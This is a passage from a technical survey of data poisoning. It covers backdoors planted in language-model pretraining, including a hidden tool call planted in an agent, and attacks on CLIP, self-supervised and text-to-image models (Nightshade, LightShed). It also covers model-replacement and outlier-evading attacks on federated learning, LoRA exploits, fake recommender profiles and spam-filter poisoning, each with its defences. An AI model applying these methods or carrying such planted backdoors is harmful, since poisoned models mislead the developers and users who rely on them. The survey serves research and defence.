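Training on $x_p$ then moves the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret itself. Text can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so the method gives each position in $x_p$ a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities using gradients, then samples tokens from them.

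*Winter Soldier* presents the technique as a way for dataset owners to find out who has trained on their data. The owner gives a suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, a randomly chosen token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being among them. With less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.4 billion parameters matched four five-token responses so closely that the probability of coincidence was about $10^{-55}$. The poison also worked on models of a different size from the one used to design it, but the attacker had to know the victim's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

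Searching the corpus for the secret would find nothing, but the poisoned texts read as jumbled words, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. *Winter Soldier* didn't test whether the secrets survive post-training. For now, Hu and colleagues' ordinary prose would probably get past a filter more easily, even though it states the planted rule openly.

### Number or share

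Other work besides that of Souly and colleagues supports measuring poison by the number of documents rather than by their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a hidden tool call in an agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. In Graf and colleagues' experiments on brand preferences, the effect before fine-tuning also depended on the number of poisoned tokens. About 0.27 million poisoned tokens had a similar effect on the 65-million- and 709-million-parameter models, although the share of poison differed by a factor of ten, and the same was true at about 2.7 million tokens.

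One reason to expect this for backdoors is that if a trigger never occurs in the clean data, adding more clean data gives the model no evidence against the planted response. More clean data can weaken the backdoor only through forgetting. Souly and colleagues did see some forgetting when they stopped adding poison and continued to train on clean text.

Percentages matter when the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, because every clean document then counts against the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, worked out how this damage should grow. Let $\theta_0$ be the best parameters for clean data, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss there, and $g$ the difference between the average gradients of poisoned and clean data. If the loss is smooth, a small share $\varepsilon$ of poison shifts the parameters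 by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that shift:

$$\text{rise in clean loss}\approx\frac{\varepsilon^{2}}{2}\;g^{\top}H^{-1}G\,H^{-1}g$$

where $G$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on clean test data. Halving the share of poison should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. In the language models that Halder and colleagues trained, the damage grew as a different, non-integer power of $\varepsilon$, which they attribute to the influence of rare examples. With either formula, the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents fades as the corpus grows.

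Sometimes neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict the result. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no other prompts.

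Their explanation is that the clean data reveal which feature matters. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is the sum of a weight $a$ on the task of listing numbers and a weight $b$ on the name Michael. The poisoned lists always contain both features, so the model can learn from them only that $a+b=1$. The clean lists contain the task without the name and aren't in German, so $a=0$ and $b=1$. Questions about other subjects that mention Michael don't involve listing numbers, so the model answers them in German only if $b$ is large. These experiments used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. They still show that a suspicious set of documents can look harmless when tested on its own.

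Even where an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the number needed varies widely with the behaviour. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 samples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages and between 100 and 250 documents to produce gibberish, while Hu and colleagues got only a weak effect from 2,500. For a harder behaviour, the number needed may also change as models and corpora grow. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of the time on models of increasing size, each trained on a correspondingly larger corpus. These were single runs, and success rates in repeated runs of the same attack at 0.1% poisoning ranged from 3.8% to 20% on the largest model, so the differences could be partly chance.

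The effect of model size is also unclear. Hu and colleagues' attack was stronger on larger models, whereas fine-tuning removed more of the brand preferences from Graf and colleagues' larger models. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted backdoors in models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no steady trend. At 70 billion parameters, a backdoor that made the model misclassify text worked well, but one that changed the sentiment of its answers failed completely.

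Counting documents can also overstate how much the result helps an attacker. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle was always getting any content into the training set, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. But if Souly and colleagues are right about sequential gradient steps, one long page might work less well than the same text spread over many pages, depending on how the developer splits and shuffles the data.

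## Poisoning image-text, self-supervised and text-to-image models

Image models also train on unlabelled web data. CLIP and similar models learn from images and their online captions, while self-supervised models learn from images alone. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) got CLIP-style models to misclassify chosen images 40% of the time by adding three poisoned image-caption pairs to a dataset of three million.

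### Contrastive training

CLIP uses one encoder for images and another for text to compute its lists of numbers, or embeddings, which mark positions in a shared space. Training takes a batch of $K$ image-caption pairs, pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th image and its caption, scaled to length 1, the loss for that image is

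$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(u_i\cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption among the $K$ in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the model favours the closest match. A second term uses the probability the model assigns to the correct image for each caption.

To see why one false pair can matter, write $p_k$ for the probability that the model currently assigns to caption $k$. Gradient descent pushes the image embedding in the direction

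$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(v_i-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k v_k\Big)$$

The push is strong for a false pair, where $p_i$ is close to 0, and almost vanishes for an honest pair that the model has already learned, where $p_i$ is close to 1. Most honest pairs are also unrelated to the false one. If only 20 captions mention a rare bird, one false pair supplies about 5% of the examples for that name. When the attacker's target is a single photograph, the dataset may contain no honest pair that contradicts the false one.

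### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis paired the target picture with several captions that contained the name of the desired class. Training can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the picture's. The captions had to vary so that moving the one picture's embedding would be easier than moving those of all the captions.

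Researchers trained 32 models and tested whether each assigned its target pictures to the attacker's chosen class out of 1,000. Poisoning 15 image-text pairs in a dataset of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled images, needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share about a thousand times as large.

Backdoor attacks required more poisoned images. Adding a small checkerboard patch to 300 of the three million training images gave an attack success rate of about 50%. The patch covered less than 1% of each image but dominated the embedding. Two unrelated images normally had a similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both carried the patch.

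As in the later language model experiments, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the dataset. The backdoor from 300 poisoned images was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and three million examples. With 75 poisoned images, it weakened once the dataset exceeded one million examples. Larger models were easier to poison. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters but worked consistently at 30 million. Those are small models by current standards, though the expired-domain test described earlier showed a similar weakness in a model trained on 400 million pairs.

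### Poisoning without captions or labels

Many self-supervised methods create two views of each image by randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring it, then train a model to give both views similar embeddings. Some also train the model to give different images dissimilar embeddings, using the same loss as above with a second view in place of the caption. A developer can later train a small classifier on the embeddings of a few clean labelled images, but an attacker who poisons the unlabelled images can still control that classifier.

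In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a coloured square at random positions on half of the training images of one category, such as Rottweilers. These 650 images made up 0.5% of the dataset. They then used clean labels to train classifiers on top of the poisoned models, and tested them on 5,000 images with the same square. For three self-supervised methods that train a model to represent different views of an image similarly, the classifiers wrongly assigned an average of 461, 830 and 1,442 images to the attacker's category. Classifiers built on clean models wrongly assigned no more than about 23.

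The square looks nearly the same in both views, so the model can match them easily by detecting it. Because the square appears only on Rottweilers, the model learns it as a feature of Rottweilers. When Saha and colleagues allowed the square in only one of the two views, the errors for the first method fell from 461 to 52. The attack barely affected two older training methods that do not compare views, but their accuracy on clean images was about 20%, compared with 50–60% for the others.

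The attack had almost no effect when the poisoned share fell to 0.05%. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) noted that such backdoors were generally much weaker than those in supervised learning. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote that invisible triggers face a particular difficulty because their effect on an image overlaps with that of the random alterations, which training teaches the model to ignore. The group therefore designed faint triggers that differ from those alterations.

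Random cropping also makes targeted attacks possible. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) joins the target picture and a picture from the desired class into one image, side by side or one above the other. When one random crop falls on each half, training makes the encoder represent the two pictures more similarly. The attacker needs no knowledge of the training data, architecture or loss. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of ten trials, depending on the datasets. A version of the Witches' Brew attack adapted to this kind of training never had a success rate above 10%.

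In their smaller dataset, 1% was 500 of the 50,000 images. Carlini and Terzis needed far fewer samples, probably because a caption can name the desired class, whereas an attacker without captions has to link the target to example pictures of that class.

### What the defences cost

Several defences stop these attacks on image-only training, but they reduce accuracy. The table shows Saha and colleagues' results for the square trigger at 1% poisoning and Liu and colleagues' results for the joined pictures.

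| Defence | Attack | Effect on attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 25% of the dataset as clean images | Square trigger | 1,683 errors → 38 | 50.1% → 44.6% |
| Distillation, 5% of the dataset as clean images | Square trigger | 1,683 errors → 54 | 50.1% → 32.1% |
| Bagging | Joined pictures | 80% success → 0% | 71.5% → 43.1% |
| Training without random cropping | Joined pictures | 80% success → 10% | 71.5% → 39.1% |

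Distillation trains a new model to reproduce the poisoned model's similarity scores on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the new model does not learn to respond to it. Bagging trains 100 encoders on 500 random images each, builds a classifier on each encoder and takes a majority vote. Few of the samples contain enough poison to affect their encoders, but 500 images are too few to train a good encoder.

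Liu and colleagues also tried to find the joined pictures by clustering the training images. This worked until the attacker cropped the pictures at random before joining them. Further training on clean images weakened the attack without lowering accuracy, but it required a large set of hand-checked images, and developers use unlabelled web data largely to avoid that work.

For image-text models, *CleanCLIP* (2023) proposes further training that combines the usual loss with separate losses for images and for text. The separate losses train each encoder on its own kind of data, which weakens false links between a trigger and a caption. The backdoors in its experiments came from 1,500 poisoned pairs out of three million, five times the number that gave Carlini and Terzis a success rate of about 50%. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) instead looks for backdoors in the finished model.

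### Nightshade

Text-to-image models also learn from captioned images, so poisoned examples can change what they generate for a particular word. Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago developed Nightshade to let artists poison the models of companies that train on their work without permission.

A dataset may contain hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small fraction show any one concept. If an attacker poisons the concept "dragon", mainly clean pictures of dragons and closely related things dilute the poison, so the size of the whole dataset gives little protection.

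The simplest attack would caption pictures of cats as dogs. It works, but it takes many samples, and a filter that compares pictures with captions can easily find them. Nightshade starts instead with real pictures of dogs and accurate captions. It generates a typical picture of a cat, $x_a$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ to each dog picture $x$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\quad\text{subject to a limit on the visible change}$$

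Here $F$ extracts a picture's features and $D$ measures the distance between two sets of features. This is the feature collision method described earlier for image classifiers. A person still sees a dog with a matching caption, but models such as Stable Diffusion learn from a compressed version of each picture, in which the dog resembles a cat. Because the generated cats are all typical examples, the poisoned pictures push the model in a consistent direction, so their effects add up.

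The Nightshade paper found that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for a prompt. The damage spreads because the model represents related words in similar ways, so an attack on "dog" also distorts pictures of puppies and huskies. Attacks on enough different concepts can make the model's pictures worse in general.

### Poison as protection for artists

The argument for Nightshade is mainly about incentives. In an interview with The Markup (2023), Shan said that the risk of damage could encourage companies to work with artists instead of taking their pictures. According to MediaNama (2024), the developers also argue that companies can ignore opt-out lists without consequences and that artists cannot check whether companies comply. An artist interviewed by Scientific American worried that image generators could end the careers of younger artists, but took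 some comfort in tools like Nightshade.

Nightshade has no effect on pictures that companies have already collected, as Shan acknowledged. Its changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Its developers expected AI companies to find ways around it eventually. An artist with only a few pictures online may be unable to affect how a model learns a common concept without help from others. The poison also affects anyone who trains on the picture, including researchers whose work the artist might not mind.

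### Detecting and removing the perturbations

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, exploited the fact that protection tools are public. A developer can run Nightshade on ordinary pictures to produce as many examples of its changes as needed. LightShed trains a neural network on such examples to reconstruct the change $\hat\delta$ from a protected picture while ignoring the picture's content. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the remaining steps. If the entropy of $\hat\delta$, a measure of how much information it contains, exceeds a threshold, LightShed marks the picture as protected. It then subtracts the reconstructed change:

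$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

The method works because the changes made by these tools are more regular than the pictures themselves.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. According to the LightShed project page, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times in total. The page concludes that neither tool can reliably keep a model from training on protected pictures.

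Detection alone would not necessarily hurt artists, because a developer who discards every flagged picture stops using their work, which is what many Nightshade users want. Removing the perturbation is a larger problem for them because it lets the developer use the picture. Either response protects the model from damage and so weakens Nightshade as a deterrent.

Removing such changes may no longer require a specialised tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". They tested six protection schemes, though not Nightshade. One of the six, Mist, is meant to stop models from copying an artist's style. When a model was trained on Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings, an automatic classifier ranked Van Gogh among its top three guesses for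 only 1.3% of the model's pictures. Cleaning the paintings with the open model FLUX before training raised this to 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for a purpose-built method.

LightShed did badly in their test on Mist. In over 85% of comparisons, people rated pictures from a model trained on unprotected images as better than pictures from a model trained on LightShed's output. But they didn't rate pictures from a model trained on uncleaned Mist images significantly worse than those from the unprotected model, so damage caused by LightShed itself may partly explain the low scores. The study was also small, with 15 participants in its main comparison.

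Pleimling and colleagues then tried to strengthen the protection by including an image-editing model in its design. With this change to a scheme that protects faces against manipulation, only 17% of the new protected pictures withstood cleaning. As with unlearnable examples, developers can also try tools released later on pictures they have already downloaded.

### Models that describe images, and models tuned on preferences

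A vision-language model takes an image and answers questions about it in text, so poisoning can change more than a label. Much like Nightshade, *Shadowcast* (2024) uses pictures with accurate descriptions. To make a model describe junk food as healthy, for example, an attacker could take pictures of healthy meals with matching text and alter their pixels so that their features resemble a hamburger's. The model then learns to associate hamburgers with descriptions of healthy food. The attack affects users who ask ordinary questions, and a person who looked through the training pairs would find nothing wrong with them.

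Attackers can also poison the later stage in which developers tune an image generator on people's choices between pairs of pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) introduces BadReward, an attack that corrupts these choices so that the generator adds unwanted content, such as blood. When the poisoned pairs were relabelled without access to the original choices, the new labels matched the attacker's 92% of the time, so checking the labels would miss most of the poisoned pairs. A statistical filter set to discard 1% of clean pairs caught only 6.4% of the poisoned ones. In one test, a filter applied to the generated pictures rejected 75% of them, yet 10 of the 64 it accepted still contained blood.

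## Malicious clients in federated learning and fake users in recommender systems

Federated learning and recommender systems learn from their own users, so an attacker can join as a user. Their operators have to accept contributions that nobody can fully check, which gives them less freedom to discard suspicious ones than a developer who collects images from the web.

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without handing over their data. For example, phones can jointly train a keyboard's next-word predictor without revealing what anyone types. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the devices, called clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data and returns the change in the weights, called an update. The server then averages the updates:

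$$G^{t+1}=G^{t}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\big)$$

Here $G^t$ is the shared model at round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is client $i$'s model after local training, $n$ is the total number of clients and $m$ is the number taking part in the round. The number $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves. If $\eta=n/m$, the new shared model is the plain average of the $m$ participating clients' models.

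An attacker who controls a client can poison its local data and let it train normally. With deeper access to the device, the attacker can instead send any model update they choose, which is called model poisoning. Model poisoning is much more powerful because a single extreme value can shift an average by any amount. For example, if nine clients send an update of 1 for some weight and a tenth sends −89, the average is −8, while the median is still 1.

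### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, applied the same arithmetic to all the weights at once. Let $X$ be a backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to receive. Setting $G^{t+1}=X$ in the formula and solving for the attacker's own submission gives a simple answer late in training, when the honest updates roughly cancel out:

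$$\tilde L\approx G^{t}+\frac{n}{\eta}\,\big(X-G^{t}\big)$$

The attacker trains $X$, multiplies its difference from the current model by $n/\eta$ and sends the result. The factor was 100 in the experiments. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor from round to round and check how well the backdoor works.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars and cars with racing stripes as birds. They also made a word predictor, trained on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users, complete chosen sentences with the attacker's word. These triggers occur in ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to alter anything once the model is in use. One malicious client raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in a single round without affecting the model's normal accuracy. Poisoning only that client's data did not plant the backdoor.

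When malicious clients could take part repeatedly, eight out of 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50% on word prediction. Data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many. (The paper gives 400 clients in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.)

The backdoor fades as honest clients continue training, especially if the trigger is a common sentence, but even a weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also reports that the backdoor fades when only one client attacks. It describes model replacement as less realistic than sending smaller backdoored updates over many rounds.

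A server that inspects individual updates could easily spot one multiplied by 100. But individual updates can leak private data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result. To evade servers that do inspect individual updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training loss for anything the server's detector would flag as unusual.

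### Aggregation rules that resist outliers

Several rules replace the average with a value that a minority of clients should not be able to change much. Let $c$ be the largest number of malicious clients the server expects in a round.

- The **median** rule takes the middle value for each weight separately.
- The **trimmed mean** drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.
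- **Krum** adopts one client's model whole. For each model it adds up the squared distances to the $m-c-2$ nearest others, and it picks the model with the smallest total.

All three give 1 in the example with ten clients. Krum has a weakness in large models, because a big change to a single weight hardly affects the total distance. Another rule, Bulyan, therefore uses Krum to select a group of models and then applies a kind of trimmed mean to them.

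These rules work best when honest updates resemble one another. In federated learning they often don't, since people type in different languages and photograph different things, and an honest client with unusual data can look like an attacker. If six clients push a weight up by 1 and four push it down by 1, the median is 1 and the four have no influence. Krum makes this problem worse because it uses only one client's update in each round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on CIFAR-10 with varied client data and no attacker. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean reached 86.6%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%.

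### Hiding within the normal spread

Rules that discard outliers can still fail against values that are only slightly off. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, worked out how far an attacker can go. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. The attacker uses their data to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each weight. To control the median, the attacker needs a majority of 26, and therefore two honest clients whose values are even more extreme than the malicious ones. Two of the 26 honest clients are about 8%, and in a bell curve 8% of values lie more than about $1.4\sigma$ above the mean. If all 24 malicious clients send $\mu+1.4\sigma$, that value will probably be the median. (The paper arrives at $1.75\sigma$ because its formula divides by all 50 clients, but its experiments used $1.5\sigma$ or less.)

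The same values can get past Krum, because a model that is slightly off in every weight may lie closer to its neighbours than an honest model that is far off in a few. With 20% of clients malicious and a shift of $1\sigma$, a CIFAR-10 model lost 66% of its normal accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, with a loss of 28%, because it diluted the malicious values with all the honest ones. Averaging also resisted a backdoor that succeeded at least 80% of the time against each of the other three rules. But it has no defence against a single huge update, which an attacker can dedicate one client to sending.

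Baruch and colleagues gave all clients the same kind of data. When client data varies, the values honest clients send are more spread out, so an attacker can send more extreme values without standing out. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, exploited this by pushing each weight in the opposite direction from honest training.

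A small example shows how this defeats the trimmed mean. Eight honest clients send −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for some weight, which average −0.5. Two malicious clients both send 4. The server drops the two largest values, both malicious, and the two smallest, −4 and −3. The remaining six average +0.5, so the weight moves the wrong way even though the rule removed every malicious value. If the honest values were ten times closer together, the shift would be ten times smaller.

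To attack Krum, the attacker shifts one model in the wrong direction and has the other malicious clients send near-copies of it, so that it has close neighbours. The attacker searches for the largest shift at which Krum still selects that model.

The table shows error rates for neural networks when 20 of 100 clients are malicious. The attacker sees only the malicious clients' data and models in the fourth column, and all clients' data and models in the last.

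| Dataset and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Model poisoning, partial knowledge | Model poisoning, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST digits, median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Cancer tissue images, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| Cancer tissue images, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
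| Cancer tissue images, median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Optimised data poisoning did much less damage. Fang and colleagues used the back-gradient method to optimise 240 poisoned digits, which took ten days of computation. The digits raised the error of a centrally trained classifier from 10% to 16%, but raised the error of a federated classifier that used the trimmed mean only from 12% to 13%.

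The group also tried a defence in which the server tests each client's model on 100 trusted examples and rejects the models that most increase the loss. This stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean, but under Krum it only reduced the error rate from 72% to 58%. Like the aggregation rules, this check requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### What a real attacker could control

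The attacks by Fang and colleagues became effective when more than 10–15% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such shares unrealistic for a large consumer service. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Each phone would cost about $25, and the attacker would also have to break into its software and avoid detection. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords. The group estimates that a realistic attacker could poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients and control the updates of at most 0.01%.

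At those levels, availability attacks did limited damage even under plain averaging. Data poisoning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. On two other datasets, the paper's summary reports losses of 9 and 10 points from model poisoning, although its detailed results show a loss of only about 2 points on the second. The server picks only a few clients per round, so most rounds include no malicious client.

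Norm bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a limit $\tau$ to length $\tau$, removed most of the remaining damage. With a limit of 2, the −89 in the earlier example becomes −2 and the average is 0.7. Norm bounding kept losses below 1 point on all three datasets, even with 1% of clients malicious. It takes no more computation than averaging, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates. Capping the amount of data each client may contribute was also effective against data poisoning.

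Federated learning also connects small groups of organisations, such as banks or hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning here because they think it unlikely that an attacker could break into a bank's systems and keep access throughout training.

These results are good evidence that Fang and colleagues' error rates don't apply to a service like Gboard, but the study measured the highest accuracy a model reached in any round. One huge update can still ruin a model under plain averaging, and the study would then count the best accuracy from before the attack. To recover that accuracy, an operator would have to notice the damage and restore the earlier version.

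The study also left out backdoors, and selecting clients at random gives less protection against them. In the Reddit experiment, eight malicious clients out of 80,000 would have taken part in only about one round in 100. Norm bounding would block the hundredfold scaling, but an attacker can scale an update up to the limit and repeat the attack.

Much also depends on how easily an attacker can create clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps out fake devices, while Fang and colleagues assume that an attacker can add many of them. The second assumption may be more realistic for a project that lets anyone join.

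### Fine-tuning language models together

Researchers are now using federated learning to fine-tune language models. To save computation, clients often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to them. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two matrices of width 8 have about 66,000 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the layer.

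*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients submit the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, and the server never checks their product. If the matrices were single numbers, for example, honest clients might send pairs such as (1, 3) and (3, 1), each with a product of 3. The pair (3, 3) contains only normal values, but its product is 9. The attack builds malicious updates from normal-looking matrices in this way, without any training data or coordination between clients. Standard anomaly detectors missed it in tests on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2.

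*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also finds federated language models highly vulnerable to malicious clients and reports that existing defences are often unstable on such large updates. It proposes identifying malicious clients from their LoRA updates alone. Such a detector would probably have to examine the product $AB$ to catch the attack by Dong and colleagues.

Poisoning during fine-tuning can also make a model refuse requests about particular topics or groups of people. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), refusals on the chosen subjects rose as the share of malicious clients grew from 1% to 20%, with both data poisoning and model poisoning. At 20%, the model also became less helpful and less safe in general, which an operator might notice.

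### Fake users in recommender systems

Recommender systems learn from ratings, purchases and clicks, which anyone who can open accounts can supply. If a film has 20 ratings averaging 3.0 and an attacker adds ten five-star ratings, the average rises to $(60+50)/30\approx 3.67$. Ten one-star ratings would lower it to 2.33. For a film with 2,000 ratings averaging 3.0, ten five-star ratings change the average by only 0.01, so new and obscure items are the easiest to promote or demote.

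Most recommenders tailor their predictions to each user, which a simple average does not do. Neighbourhood methods predict a user's rating from those of people with similar tastes, so a fake profile must resemble real users to affect the predictions. In 2004, Lam and Riedl described early attacks of this kind in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. A shill is someone who secretly promotes a product for its seller. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) names two early forms, the random attack and the average attack. Both give the target item an extreme rating and rate other items to make the profile look real. The random attack draws those other ratings from around the overall average, while the average attack uses ratings around each item's own average and so looks more natural.

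Later attackers optimised the whole profile against a particular algorithm. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, gives each user $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and each item $j$ a list $v_j$, and predicts the rating as $u_i\cdot v_j$. Training chooses the lists to fit the known ratings, with a penalty on large values:

$$\min_{u,v}\ \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{rated}}\big(M_{ij}-u_i\cdot v_j\big)^2+2\lambda\Big(\sum_i\|u_i\|^2+\sum_j\|v_j\|^2\Big)$$

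Here $M_{ij}$ is the rating that user $i$ gave item $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A fake user can change $v_j$ by rating item $j$, and this changes the prediction for every real user. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, calculated the effect of one such rating. If the users' lists stay fixed, raising a fake user's rating of item $j$ slightly moves $v_j$ at the rate

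$$\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i\ \text{rated}\ j}u_iu_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\tilde u$$

where $\tilde u$ is the fake user's list and $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum grows with the number of people who rated the item, so popular items are again harder to move. The attacker uses these rates to adjust the fake ratings step by step, retraining the recommender each time. The goal can be to raise or lower chosen items, to make predictions worse in general, or to promote one item while disturbing the others as little as possible.

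On MovieLens, a public set of 20 million film ratings, optimised fake users shifted predictions more than random ones did. But the basic attack picks the films to rate at random, while real people mostly rate popular films, so a standard statistical test could distinguish the fake users from real ones. Li and colleagues then kept the fake ratings close to each film's normal distribution of ratings. This made the attack slightly weaker, but the same test no longer found a significant difference between fake and real users ($p\approx0.7$).

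A fake profile that passes one test can still be detected in other ways. Li and colleagues suggest looking for unusual correlations between ratings. A company can also check data their study did not include, such as when accounts opened and whether many of them rated the same item within a few days. Li and colleagues assumed a worst case, in which the attacker knew the algorithm and all of its data.

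*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* optimises fake user profiles to attack neighbourhood-based recommenders. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) targets systems that show each user a short ranked list, and uses influence functions to find the real users who matter most to the target item. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites an attack on recommenders trained by federated learning, where a fake user can send false updates as well as false ratings.

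Recommenders built on language models may read titles, descriptions and reviews as well as ratings. A seller can then try to influence the recommendations through the wording of a product page, without any fake accounts. This counts as data poisoning only if the developer also trains the model on that text.

### Spam filters that keep learning

Recommenders and spam filters often retrain on new data, which gives an attacker repeated chances to influence them. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by comparing the share $s$ of spam messages that contain it with the share $h$ of legitimate messages that do. Before some smoothing for rare words, the score is

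$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "meeting" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is about 0.05, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker sends 100 emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The user correctly marks them as spam, and the filter retrains. "Meeting" then appears in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.51. A word that had appeared in 10 legitimate messages and no spam goes from 0 to 0.91. The filter starts to block ordinary mail, and a user who keeps finding real messages in the spam folder may turn it off.

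Nelson and colleagues found that this dictionary attack could make the filter useless when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. They also described a focused attack, which uses only words likely to appear in a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The filter then blocks that email. In both attacks the labels are correct, since the attacker's messages really are spam.

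One defence measures how much each new email would increase the spam filter's errors if it joined the training set, and rejects the most harmful ones. This works well against dictionary emails, which affect many words at once. A focused attack is harder to catch because its damage appears only when the targeted email arrives. Fang and colleagues later adapted this defence for federated learning.

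### Steering a bandit algorithm

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, such as news articles to show, observes a reward such as a click, and gradually favours the options with the highest average reward. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who can alter the rewards before they reach the algorithm and wants it to choose an inferior option $K$.

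The attacker leaves the rewards for $K$ alone. Whenever the algorithm picks another option $i$, the attacker lowers the reward just enough that

$$\hat\mu_i\ \le\ \hat\mu_K-2\beta$$

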